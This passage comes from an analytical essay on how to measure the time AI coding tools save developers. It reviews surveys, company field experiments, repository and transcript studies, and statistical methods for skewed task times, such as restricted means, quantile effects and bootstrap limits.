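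Forgetting could explain the gap more easily if the failures were common. If they happened on a fifth of the issues, the missing time would come to about 3.6 hours for each affected issue. But failures that frequent would no longer be rare, and people would be less likely to forget them.

The experts had done none of the work and had no failures to forget, yet their forecasts were further from the result than the developers' were. This suggests a cause other than forgotten failures. The developers may have started with a strong expectation and seen too little to change it, since their estimate afterwards was only four percentage points from their own forecast.

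Developers' own records would not have helped them much. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, Becker points out that developers wrote down their forecasts beforehand and their actual times afterwards. Across all developers, these records do suggest a slowdown, because issues where AI was allowed took longer on average than developers had forecast for unaided work, while the other issues took slightly less time than forecast. But each developer completed only about 15 issues, split between the two conditions, and the times varied widely. METR's estimate for one participant ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so even someone who remembered every failure perfectly could still have been unsure whether AI had helped.

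Developers may also have judged their speed by how much effort the work took. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and the browser maintainer found that repetitive tasks became more engaging, almost like a game, but probably not faster. Another participant noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, but people can have good reasons to keep a tool that makes work more pleasant without making it faster.

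Patrick McKenzie, who hosts the podcast, suggests that absorbed programmers lose track of time. If AI makes work more absorbing, that could make the work seem shorter than it was. But The Pragmatic Engineer speculates that waiting for a model interrupts concentration. If so, developers would lose track of time more often without AI, and would underestimate how long work took without it. They would then underestimate how much AI helps, but they actually overestimated it.

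Forgotten failures may therefore contribute to the gap, but prior expectations, noisy experience and reduced effort explain the evidence at least as well. Asking developers for an estimate immediately after each issue would help separate these causes. If they were just as optimistic then, forgetting would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Becker concludes from the trial only that self-reported speedups are unreliable, not that they are always too high.

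### Surveys of developers

More recent surveys report much larger savings. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one.

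METR gives several reasons to doubt its survey results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. They may also have overcorrected or had different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

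Despite these doubts, the typical respondent may still have saved time. Most of the experiments available for comparison date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Some of the difference in their results may therefore reflect real improvement in the tools.

A single multiplier also doesn't show whether respondents included their worst tasks. Suppose that AI cuts a developer's typical task from 60 minutes to 20, but one task in twenty takes her an extra eight hours. She does her typical task three times as fast, but her total time for twenty tasks falls only from 20 hours to about 14 hours 40 minutes, which makes her less than 1.4 times as fast overall. She could honestly give either figure in answer to METR's question about speed, and readers couldn't tell which one she had given.

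Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. That rise is hard to interpret because most of the 2026 answers described trust only under certain conditions. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was trust when the output is easy to verify. Another 16% trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Most developers therefore seem to know that the output can be wrong, which should protect them from obvious errors, but less from plausible ones that take hours to discover.

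## Evidence from code repositories, company records and agent transcripts

Developers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable, so researchers also study records of the developers' work. Version-control systems log every commit (a saved set of changes) and every pull request, along with who reviewed it, how long it waited and whether someone later reverted it. But these records show output rather than time spent working, and they often contain no trace of a wrong approach that a developer tried and abandoned.

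A count of finished work reflects lost time indirectly. If a developer works fixed hours on the same kind of task, the number she finishes each week is her hours divided by her mean task time, so a 25% rise in the count means a 20% fall in mean task time. In the earlier example of a hundred tasks, the time lost on five wrong paths cancelled the time saved on the other 95. Her weekly count would therefore not have changed, even though her median task was a third faster.

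The conversion fails if she splits her tasks, switches to easier ones or works different hours. If she used to finish ten tasks in a 40-hour week and now finishes twelve in a 48-hour week, her task count has risen by 20% but she has saved no time.

### Three company field experiments

The first large field experiments tested code completion. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. The companies randomly chose which of 4,867 developers could use GitHub Copilot first. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. If their hours and tasks stayed the same, they spent about 21% less time on each pull request.

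Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on developers who used Copilot because they were offered it. This assumes that the offer changed their output only by getting them to use the tool. The estimated increases in output were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

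At all three companies, developers completed no pull requests in more than 60% of weeks. One developer at Microsoft completed 892 in a single week, about a thousand times the average, presumably through automation. With weekly output this variable, a day lost to a wrong approach would be very hard to detect.

At Accenture, Copilot seems to have led to more trial and error. Developers using it ran 92% more builds, in which they compile their code to see whether it works, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. This implies that successful builds rose by roughly 60% while failed builds more than doubled. Cui and colleagues note that developers may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to check for errors. A failed build usually exposes a fault quickly, so the extra failures are weak evidence of long delays. At Microsoft, the success rate barely changed.

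For Microsoft, the study also measured how long pull requests took to merge. The estimated effect was a 7% shorter wait, with an interval from 57% shorter to 43% longer. All the Microsoft quality measures are weekly averages for each developer, so they do not show whether the slowest reviews became slower, and they do not include incidents in live systems.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues extended this work to agents. They compared adopters with similar developers from a year earlier, measuring output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The comparison assumes that both groups' output would have followed the same path without the tool. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, but people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. The researchers applied the same method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found 23% more commits. Some of the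 measured effect of AI could therefore be an increase in activity that would have happened anyway, though the effect of synchronous agents is far larger than 23%.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Cumulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% (194 to 263) | +741% (704 to 779) | +658% (512 to 805) | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% (30 to 42) | +109% (104 to 114) | +34% (29 to 38) | about +180% |
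| Pull requests created | +11% (6 to 16) | +65% (61 to 70) | +72% (61 to 83) | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% (10 to 17) | +26% (24 to 27) | +14% (13 to 15) | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% (2 to 18) | +20% (15 to 25) | Not estimated | about +30% |

The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors and do not account for bias in the comparison. For commits, the cumulative gain is 40% with autocomplete, 140% with synchronous agents added and 180% with all three. These totals add up estimates from different groups of developers, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025.

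The commit figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as prolific ones. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. With synchronous agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a gain of about 70% in total commits, compared with the reported 109%.

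The release figures cover fewer people, because most adopters had released nothing in the weeks before adoption and so had no baseline. The gain was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for the other two agents, with intervals of about −15% to 17% for GitHub's and −8% to 9% for Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies output at one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by the factor

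G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results has θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and from that the formula predicts a 54% gain in files changed, close to the measured 51%. Applied again at each later stage, it predicts a 9% gain in releases. Even unlimited code could raise output at the next stage by only 59%, because people would still have to review the code and fit it together.

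The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases does not measure wasted work, because good code may wait for a reviewer and one release can contain more features than another. The data cover only a project's main branches and omit anything that users later deleted, so the commit count excludes much abandoned work. The researchers capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, which makes the averages more stable but hides exceptional weeks.

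A count of pull requests can include abandoned work, because it includes requests that nobody merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71% of agents' pull requests overall, but only 43% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. The unmerged ones tended to be larger, and many had failed several automatic checks. In some of them, the agent probably took a wrong approach, while others may have been experiments or duplicates of somebody else's work.

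### When a reviewer or maintainer loses the time

Suppose an agent helps a developer finish a change in 40 minutes instead of an hour. The code passes its tests, but it rests on a false assumption about how customer data is stored. A reviewer spends two hours tracing the problem and explaining it, and the developer then fixes it in ten minutes. The developer has still saved ten minutes, but the team has lost almost two hours overall. If the reviewer misses the problem, a maintainer may spend a day on it months later.

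A study that counts only the developer's output would record a small gain here. The result could be even more misleading if the reviewer is in the comparison group, because the extra review leaves the reviewer less time to code and makes AI users look better. This could happen at Accenture, which randomised individuals. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their comparison group from the year before, but their estimates still leave out the reviewer's time.

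Comparing whole firms captures more of these losses. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They assume that firms adopting early, late or never would have followed similar trends without the tools. They argue that this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take some firms much longer than others. But a firm might buy agents just as it begins to expand, which would bias the comparison.

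After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton found only small, statistically insignificant increases in the number of tasks and projects that firms completed, and their estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. They also used machine learning to predict how long each task should take and found no sign that tasks had become longer, so larger tasks probably don't explain why output grew less than code.

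This is the strongest evidence that AI shifts some work onto reviewers, but the estimates are averages across firms. Longer reviews could mean ten more minutes on every change or several more days on a few. Reviews could also take longer because reviewers have more changes to read, even if each change is as good as before.

Reviewers may also check less when their load grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached that goal after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow as they used it more. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same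 work into more of them.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the rate of reverts or later fixes, which suggests that lighter review did not let many more faults through. But each developer was producing nearly twice as many pull requests, so a constant rate still means nearly twice as many reverts. The company was unusually favourable to AI, and developers chose when to adopt it.

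Automated review has had mixed effects elsewhere. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Maintainers handled people's pull requests more efficiently, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. The total burden on maintainers grew because both people and bots submitted more code, although people's contributions later declined.

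*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reported a 31.8% drop in average code review time after 300 engineers at an Indian health company gained an in-house coding assistant and AI reviewer. The researchers worked for the company and compared two successive six-month periods without random assignment. The AI reviewer was already available in the first period, so the drop does not measure the effect of introducing it.

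Short waits can also mean that pull requests were merged without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median agent pull request on GitHub merged faster than the median human one in every month studied. Among projects that accepted agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median merge times could stay low even if the number of very slow reviews were growing, and they leave out pull requests that were never merged.

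### Reverted changes and later repairs

A revert is the clearest sign in a repository that somebody regretted a change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests from five agents for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, compared with 11.5% of people's (odds ratio 95% interval 0.44 to 0.57). They reverted 14.5% of Devin's (odds ratio 95% interval 1.11 to 1.54). The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from people's, though the comparison included only 267 pull requests from Claude Code.

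These rates depend heavily on what counts as a revert. Kraishan looked for commits that had revert-like messages and touched the file a pull request had changed most. This method misses rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts and may include reverts of other changes to the same file. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted reverted commits instead and reports a rate of 1.6% for people and 1.1% for Claude Code. The rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% higher than the rate for people. In both studies the agents differ from one another as much as they differ from people, and neither study could give them all comparable tasks.

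A low revert rate also doesn't show how much time bad changes waste, because undoing a change takes seconds but finding out that it caused a problem can take days. At Kraishan's rates, Codex's reverts would take as much time in total as people's if each one took 1.9 times as long to deal with. The records don't include these times.

Kraishan describes the data as heavy-tailed and uses rank-based methods for most comparisons. These test whether one group's values are usually larger, without letting a few extreme cases dominate. If the most-revised file needed 2,000 later commits instead of 200, its rank and the test result would stay the same. The methods are therefore suitable for comparing typical maintenance, but not for measuring the total damage from rare disasters.

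People may repair faulty code without reverting it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which agents' code disappeared from projects at about the same rate as people's but was corrected at 1.49 times the rate. In another study it covers, people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. According to the review, such comparisons can reverse depending on the time window and unit of code that researchers choose. People clearly do some of the repair work, but these counts do not show whether a small number of faults take up most of it.

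### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Transcripts of agent sessions contain failed attempts that never reach a repository. In February 2026, METR published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. For each person and day, Deng divided an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI by the time spent on it with AI. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. Deng treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

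Time with AI was measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, a language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output. The instructions excluded failed or abandoned work from this estimate, but messages typed during that work still counted toward the time with AI, so a visible wrong path correctly lowers the factor.

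The method misses failures that leave no sign in the transcript. Suppose a developer spends 40 minutes on a failed attempt at a two-hour task, closes the session without comment and succeeds in a new 30-minute session. The true factor is 120/70, or 1.7. But the model tends to count a session as successful unless the user objects, and it scores each session separately. If it credits both sessions with two hours of work, the measured factor is 3.4. If the developer had also spent four hours between the sessions undoing the first attempt by hand, the true factor would be 0.39, but the measured one would still be 3.4 because the transcripts don't include those hours.

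Running agents in parallel raises the factor because the method counts a person's time only once. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour, each doing two hours' worth of work, gets a factor of 6. If one agent fails and the model detects the failure, the factor is 4, which is still a large saving. The person with the highest factor averaged more than 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, the highest factor could reflect a different kind of work as well as the benefit of running agents in parallel.

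The estimates of time without AI are also rough. Deng checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones, and they were usually within a factor of two or three, mostly higher. Staff members' own estimates of their speedup were lower than the measured factors. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated unaided time was for work that would not have happened without AI, so AI did not save that time.

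Averaging such factors can exaggerate the time saved. Suppose five tasks would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, four take five hours and one takes half an hour. The factors are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 20, which average 5.6, but the total time falls from 50 hours to 20.5, a speedup of only 2.4 times. Large losses have little effect on this mean, because a factor cannot fall below zero. If the fifth task took 50 hours, the mean factor would still be 1.64, although the total would have risen from 50 hours to 70. Deng's calculation reduces the problem by adding up the work within each day before dividing, but an average over days can still give too much weight to a few days with very large factors.

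### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a version of METR's approach to finished code in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate and divided those hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change. The results below cover 41 core contributors, with 90% intervals in brackets.

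| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 unaided hours | At least 24 unaided hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% (10.0 to 21.6) | 2.0% (0.7 to 5.8) |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3 to 9.5) | 0.7% (0.3 to 1.8) |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7 to 9.2) | 1.0% (0.5 to 2.0) |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0 to 20.1) | 5.1% (4.1 to 6.5) |
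| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% (22.7 to 27.7) | 8.2% (6.8 to 9.9) |

The increase since late 2025 is too large to be due to chance alone, although the intervals are probably too narrow because they treat repeated days from the same 41 people as independent. The 2.0% in the first quarter represents only two days.

A few such days can account for much of the average. Suppose 8.2% of days average 48 hours' worth of unaided work and the rest average 6. The mean is then about 9.4 hours, and the exceptional days make up 42% of the total. In the latest quarter, 75% of contributor-days still fell below 12 hours, so the typical day changed much less than the mean might suggest.

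Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The models had to estimate the time needed to reproduce the exact code, so wordier code could raise the estimates without being more useful. Estimates also varied between models. For the median pull request, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimate for one person's day can also exceed 24 hours, because the analysis credits that person with all the merged work of agents they ran in parallel.

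This analysis includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out almost all failures. If an engineer spends Monday and Tuesday on an attempt she abandons, then merges 30 hours' worth of work on Wednesday, only Wednesday appears. It counts as an exceptionally productive day, although she averaged ten hours' worth of work a day over the three days.

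## How to report the distribution of outcomes

Most of the studies described so far report one average with an interval, from which readers can't work out how much time the slowest tasks took. A manager planning a year of work needs total hours, while a developer who has promised a fix by Friday needs to know how late the fix might be. Researchers can serve both by publishing several summaries of the same data.

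### A summary for each purpose

The ratio of means reflects total hours, so it is useful for budgeting and staffing. The median describes a typical task. An upper quantile of elapsed times is more useful for setting deadlines.

For exposure to large losses, researchers can average the slowest tasks, for example the slowest 5%. Financial analysts call the equivalent figure for investments expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk. If Q(0.95) is the 0.95 quantile of task times and times vary continuously, it equals

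E[T | T ≥ Q(0.95)]

The table shows these summaries for the earlier example of a hundred one-hour tasks, of which 95 take 40 minutes with AI and five take 440 minutes.

| Purpose | Summary | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total hours | Mean | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Typical task | Median | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Typical proportional change | Geometric mean | 60 | 45 | −25% |
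| Deadline met nine times in ten | 0.9 quantile | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Deadline met 99 times in 100 | 0.99 quantile | 60 | 440 | +633% |
| Exposure to large losses | Mean of the slowest 5% | 60 | 440 | +633% |
| None of the above | Mean after dropping the slowest 5% | 60 | 40 | −33% |

The 0.95 quantile would not reflect the time lost on wrong paths. Exactly 95 tasks finish in 40 minutes, so it would be 40 minutes even if each wrong path took a week. The mean of the slowest 5% of tasks, however, rises with every hour lost. With AI, these tasks contribute 22 of the 60 minutes in the overall mean, compared with 3 minutes without AI.

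Quantiles for single tasks can make a larger project look less risky than it is. Suppose a project consists of ten of these tasks and wrong paths occur independently. The chance that at least one task goes wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The project takes ten hours without AI. With AI, it takes 6 hours 40 minutes if no task goes wrong and at least 13 hours 20 minutes if any does.

The last row of the table shows the damage from trimming, which means removing extreme values before averaging. The common rule of dropping values more than three standard deviations above the group's mean has the same effect here, because 440 minutes is more than four standard deviations above that mean. Trimming can also hide a benefit of AI if the longest tasks occur without it.

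Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, reject trimming for medical costs because the extreme values are real costs rather than contamination. Some long task times are errors, though, for example when someone leaves a timer running overnight. Researchers can correct these using evidence about the individual record, ideally without knowing whether the person had access to AI, and report the result with and without the corrections.

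### Lessons from medical trials

Researchers have disagreed for decades about which average to use when comparing the costs of medical treatments. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, argue for the ordinary mean because a health service can multiply it by the number of patients to get a budget, which it cannot do with a median or a geometric mean.

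Figures for two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding show how much the choice of average matters. Removing the lining of the womb cost 29% less than hysterectomy by the ordinary mean, the only one of the three averages reported that gives the saving to the budget. The difference was 38% by the geometric mean and 50% by the median.

The choice can also change whether a difference looks like chance. In a back-pain trial that Thompson and Barber discuss, an exercise programme cost £360 per patient on average and usual care cost £508. A t test, which compares means, gave a P value of 0.32, so a difference at least that large would arise about a third of the time if the true means were equal. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, gave 0.02 on the same data. A rank test would also show a very strong difference in the hundred-task example, because a randomly chosen task with AI is faster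 than one without it 95% of the time, even though total hours are the same.

The main argument for using log models instead is that they can give more precise estimates. O'Hagan and Stevens (2003) argue in *Assessing and Comparing Costs* that technically valid methods can be inefficient, and even misleading, if they ignore the skew in cost data. The gain in precision can be large. If task times are lognormal and log times have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a comparison of ordinary means needs about 72% more tasks than a log regression to estimate the ratio of mean times with the same precision.

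Most of that advantage comes from assuming that the spread is the same with and without AI. If the analyst estimates the two spreads separately, ordinary means need only about 15% more tasks. An assistant that causes rare failures widens the spread, and the log regression gets most of its precision by assuming that this widening doesn't happen.

In *Why Transform Y?*, Mullahy and Norton recommend leaving the outcome untransformed when researchers want effects in natural units such as dollars. In their simulations, ordinary regression and Poisson regression on the raw outcome both estimated the effects correctly. They mainly criticize models that need an extra, somewhat arbitrary parameter, often because some outcomes are zero. This criticism applies less to the logarithm of task time, since no task takes zero minutes.

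Mihaylova and colleagues recommend simple comparisons of means when each group has at least several hundred observations, though thousands may be needed. For smaller samples, they suggest using fairly simple models of the skew and checking how much the result depends on the model. Many AI trials have samples this small. They could report the ratio of means as the estimate of hours saved, along with the log-scale estimate and each group's spread of log times. Readers could tell from a large gap between the two estimates that a few long tasks strongly affect the result.

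### Curves and quantile effects

A graph of the whole distribution lets readers find most of these summaries. A survival curve plots the share of tasks still unfinished at each time, and the area under it equals the mean. Without AI, the curve for the hundred tasks stays at 100% until 60 minutes and then drops to zero. With AI, it falls to 5% at 40 minutes and stays there until it drops to zero at 440 minutes.

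Between 40 and 60 minutes, the AI curve is 95 percentage points lower, an area of 0.95 × 20 = 19 minutes. From 60 to 440 minutes, it is 5 points higher, an area of 0.05 × 380 = 19 minutes. The areas cancel, so the means are equal. A logarithmic time axis makes the long tail easier to fit on a page, but areas on it no longer correspond to minutes.

The horizontal gaps between the same curves are the quantile effects. In the example, AI saves 20 minutes at every quantile up to 0.95 and adds 380 minutes at every quantile above it. The average of these effects over all quantiles is the difference in means, which is again zero. Estimates near the top need especially clear uncertainty intervals, because with a hundred tasks, the slowest 5% includes only five tasks.

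### What happened to individual tasks

A quantile effect compares distributions, not individual tasks. Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks take 40 minutes and five take 440, both with and without AI. Every quantile effect is zero. AI may have made no difference to any task, or it may have shortened five tasks from 440 minutes to 40 and lengthened five others from 40 to 440. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) explains that, for the same reason, researchers cannot identify the tenth of people in an experiment who were worst affected.

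The distributions of task times with and without AI can still limit how many tasks AI could have lengthened or shortened past a given threshold. Suppose 5% of tasks take more than two hours without AI and 8% do with it. AI must have pushed between 3% and 8% of tasks over two hours. It may also have kept up to 5% of tasks from taking that long.

Information researchers had before the trial can narrow these limits. *What's the Harm?* (2022) calculates limits on the share of people a treatment harms for each kind of case, then combines them. Suppose half the tasks are new features, where AI cuts the share over two hours from 10% to 2%, and half are bug fixes, where AI raises it from 0% to 14%. The overall shares are still 5% without AI and 8% with it. But AI must now have pushed at least 7% of all tasks over two hours, because no bug fix took that long without it.

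The Makarov bounds extend the idea to losses of any size, and *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) sets them out formally. Let F0(t) be the share of tasks that finish within t minutes without AI, and F1(t) the share that do with it. For continuous times, the share of tasks on which AI loses more than L minutes is at least

the largest value, over all t, of F0(t) − F1(t + L)

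and at most

1 minus the largest value, over all t, of F1(t + L) − F0(t)

These limits are often far apart. In the earlier lognormal example, where AI cut the median by 20% but left the mean unchanged, AI could have added more than two hours to as few as 0.3% of tasks or as many as 18%. The upper limit is high because 19% of tasks took more than two hours with AI, and almost all of them might have been quick without it.

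Getting a single figure requires an assumption, such as rank invariance, under which tasks keep the same order from fastest to slowest with or without AI. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) restates the standard result that this assumption determines the whole distribution of individual effects. In the lognormal example, the share of tasks on which AI loses more than two hours would then be 1.5%. But the assumption is doubtful for wrong paths, since a bad suggestion can turn an easy task into the longest one of the month.

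Random assignment can support a weaker but safer conclusion. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to test hypotheses such as "AI added more than an hour to at most ten of the tasks where people had it". Researchers subtract each pattern of individual effects that fits the hypothesis from the recorded times. If the remaining times would be surprising under random assignment for every such pattern, they can reject the hypothesis and conclude that AI added more than an hour to more than ten tasks. They don't need to assume anything about the shape of the distribution.

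Some versions of the test give extra weight to the highest values, which helps when the treatment makes the upper tail heavier. Choosing a version after looking at the data would invalidate the result, so Kim and colleagues combine several versions and correct for having used more than one. In an experiment on training teachers, their combined test suggested that roughly half of those trained had benefited, while a single version could have suggested that only a small minority had.

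Kallus gives a similar one-sided bound for averages. If a tenth of all tasks are bugs that depend on timing, and AI adds an average of 30 minutes to them, then it must add an average of at least 30 minutes to the worst-affected tenth of all tasks. The true average could be much larger, because the worst-affected tasks may come from several categories.

### Unfinished tasks

A study that drops unfinished tasks may lose most of its evidence about rare, costly failures. Researchers should count the unfinished tasks in each group and keep the data on how long people spent on them. If a developer gives up on the assistant and finishes by hand, researchers should keep timing the task and leave it in the AI group.

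*Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022) reports an experiment in which only about half of the control group finished two of the tasks within the time limit. The researchers capped the recorded times at that limit and noted that the difference between the groups might have been larger without it.

Survival methods treat a task that was stopped early as one that took at least as long as the recorded time. *Too much information* (2022) uses the best-known one, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, for computer searches that researchers stopped early. The estimated share of unfinished tasks starts at 100%. Whenever d tasks finish out of n still in progress, the estimator multiplies that share by 1 − d/n.

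Suppose three tasks finish after 30, 50 and 90 minutes, a developer drops a fourth after 60, and a fifth is still going when the study stops at 120. The estimated share of tasks still unfinished falls to 80% at 30 minutes and 60% at 50. The dropped task leaves the calculation at 60 minutes, so two tasks remain. When one of them finishes at 90 minutes, the estimated share halves to 30%.

The area under this curve up to the two-hour limit is 79 minutes. Statisticians call this area the restricted mean. It is the average across all tasks, counting each task's time or the limit, whichever is smaller. Averaging only the three finished tasks would have given 57 minutes. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the difference in restricted means for medical trials and stress that researchers must state the limit.

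The choice of limit can change the estimated saving. In the hundred-task example, AI reduces the restricted mean by 27% with a two-hour limit, by 17% with a four-hour limit and not at all with an eight-hour limit. All three figures are correct, but only the last includes the full length of the failures. Where the data allow, a study should report results for several limits, including one beyond the point where most people finish or give up.

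Royston and Parmar prefer the restricted mean to the hazard ratio, the most common summary in survival analysis. For task times, a hazard ratio compares the rates at which the two groups finish their remaining tasks. A single ratio makes sense only if it stays roughly constant over time, which it doesn't when an assistant finishes most tasks sooner but leaves a few running much longer.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that a dropped task had the same prospects as the tasks still in progress at that moment, but people often drop tasks because the work is going badly. A simple check is to calculate the restricted mean under both extremes. In the example, it is 70 minutes if the dropped task would have finished at once and 82 minutes if it would have run to the limit. When many tasks are missing, such a range is more informative than a precise estimate that depends on the assumption.

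### Counting rare failures

Researchers need to choose a definition of failure in advance, and it must apply both with and without AI. For example, a failure could be a task that takes at least 120 minutes longer than forecast. Suppose the three worst overruns are 130, 140 and 400 minutes with AI, and 170, 180 and 190 minutes without it. A cutoff of 120 minutes gives three failures in each group, 150 minutes gives one with AI and three without, and 210 minutes gives one with AI and none without. A researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing these results could report that failures were equally common, less common or more common with AI.

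If 2% of tasks fail, the chance that a sample of 50 tasks includes no failures is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If n tasks include no failures, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 50 tasks the bound is about 6%, and ruling out a rate of 2% takes about 150 tasks without a failure.

Even if none of the 136 AI-allowed issues in METR's early-2025 trial had met a chosen definition of failure, the true failure rate could still have been about 2.2%. At that rate, failures that each wasted 15 hours would cancel a 20-minute saving on every other task. A trial of this size can rule out frequent severe failures, but not rare ones that waste many hours.

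Comparing two failure rates takes more data. A study needs almost 600 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% without AI to 5% with it, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per group.

These figures assume that tasks are independent, but some developers may be more prone to wrong paths than others. If 20 developers each contribute 30 tasks and the correlation in failures between tasks by the same developer is 0.05, the 600 tasks provide about as much information on the failure rate as 245 independent ones. Recruiting more developers then improves the estimate more than collecting more tasks from each.

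Estimating the mean is just as demanding. In the hundred-task example, the times with AI have a standard deviation of 87 minutes. With a hundred such tasks, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 17 minutes on either side, so the estimated effect on total hours could be off by 28% in either direction. Reducing that margin to 5% would take about 3,200 tasks with AI.

### Intervals that are too narrow

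Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a mean because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A computer draws thousands of samples from the recorded tasks, allowing the same task to appear more than once in a sample, and calculates the mean of each. The middle 95% of those means forms the interval. Becker and colleagues used a bootstrap for the interval on their simple ratio of means.

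The bootstrap can only reuse times that the study recorded. Suppose 98% of tasks take 40 minutes with AI and 2% take 440 minutes, so the true mean is 48 minutes. In 36% of studies with 50 such tasks, every recorded time is 40 minutes. Every sample the bootstrap draws from them also averages 40, so the interval runs from 40 to 40. The 95% interval therefore misses the true mean in more than a third of studies.

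In this example, a larger study solves the problem, but it may not if the tail follows a power law with an exponent α between 1 and 2, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) cites Athreya's 1987 proof that the ordinary bootstrap for a mean remains unreliable in such cases even as the sample grows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate exponents in this range for cost and effort overruns in technology projects.

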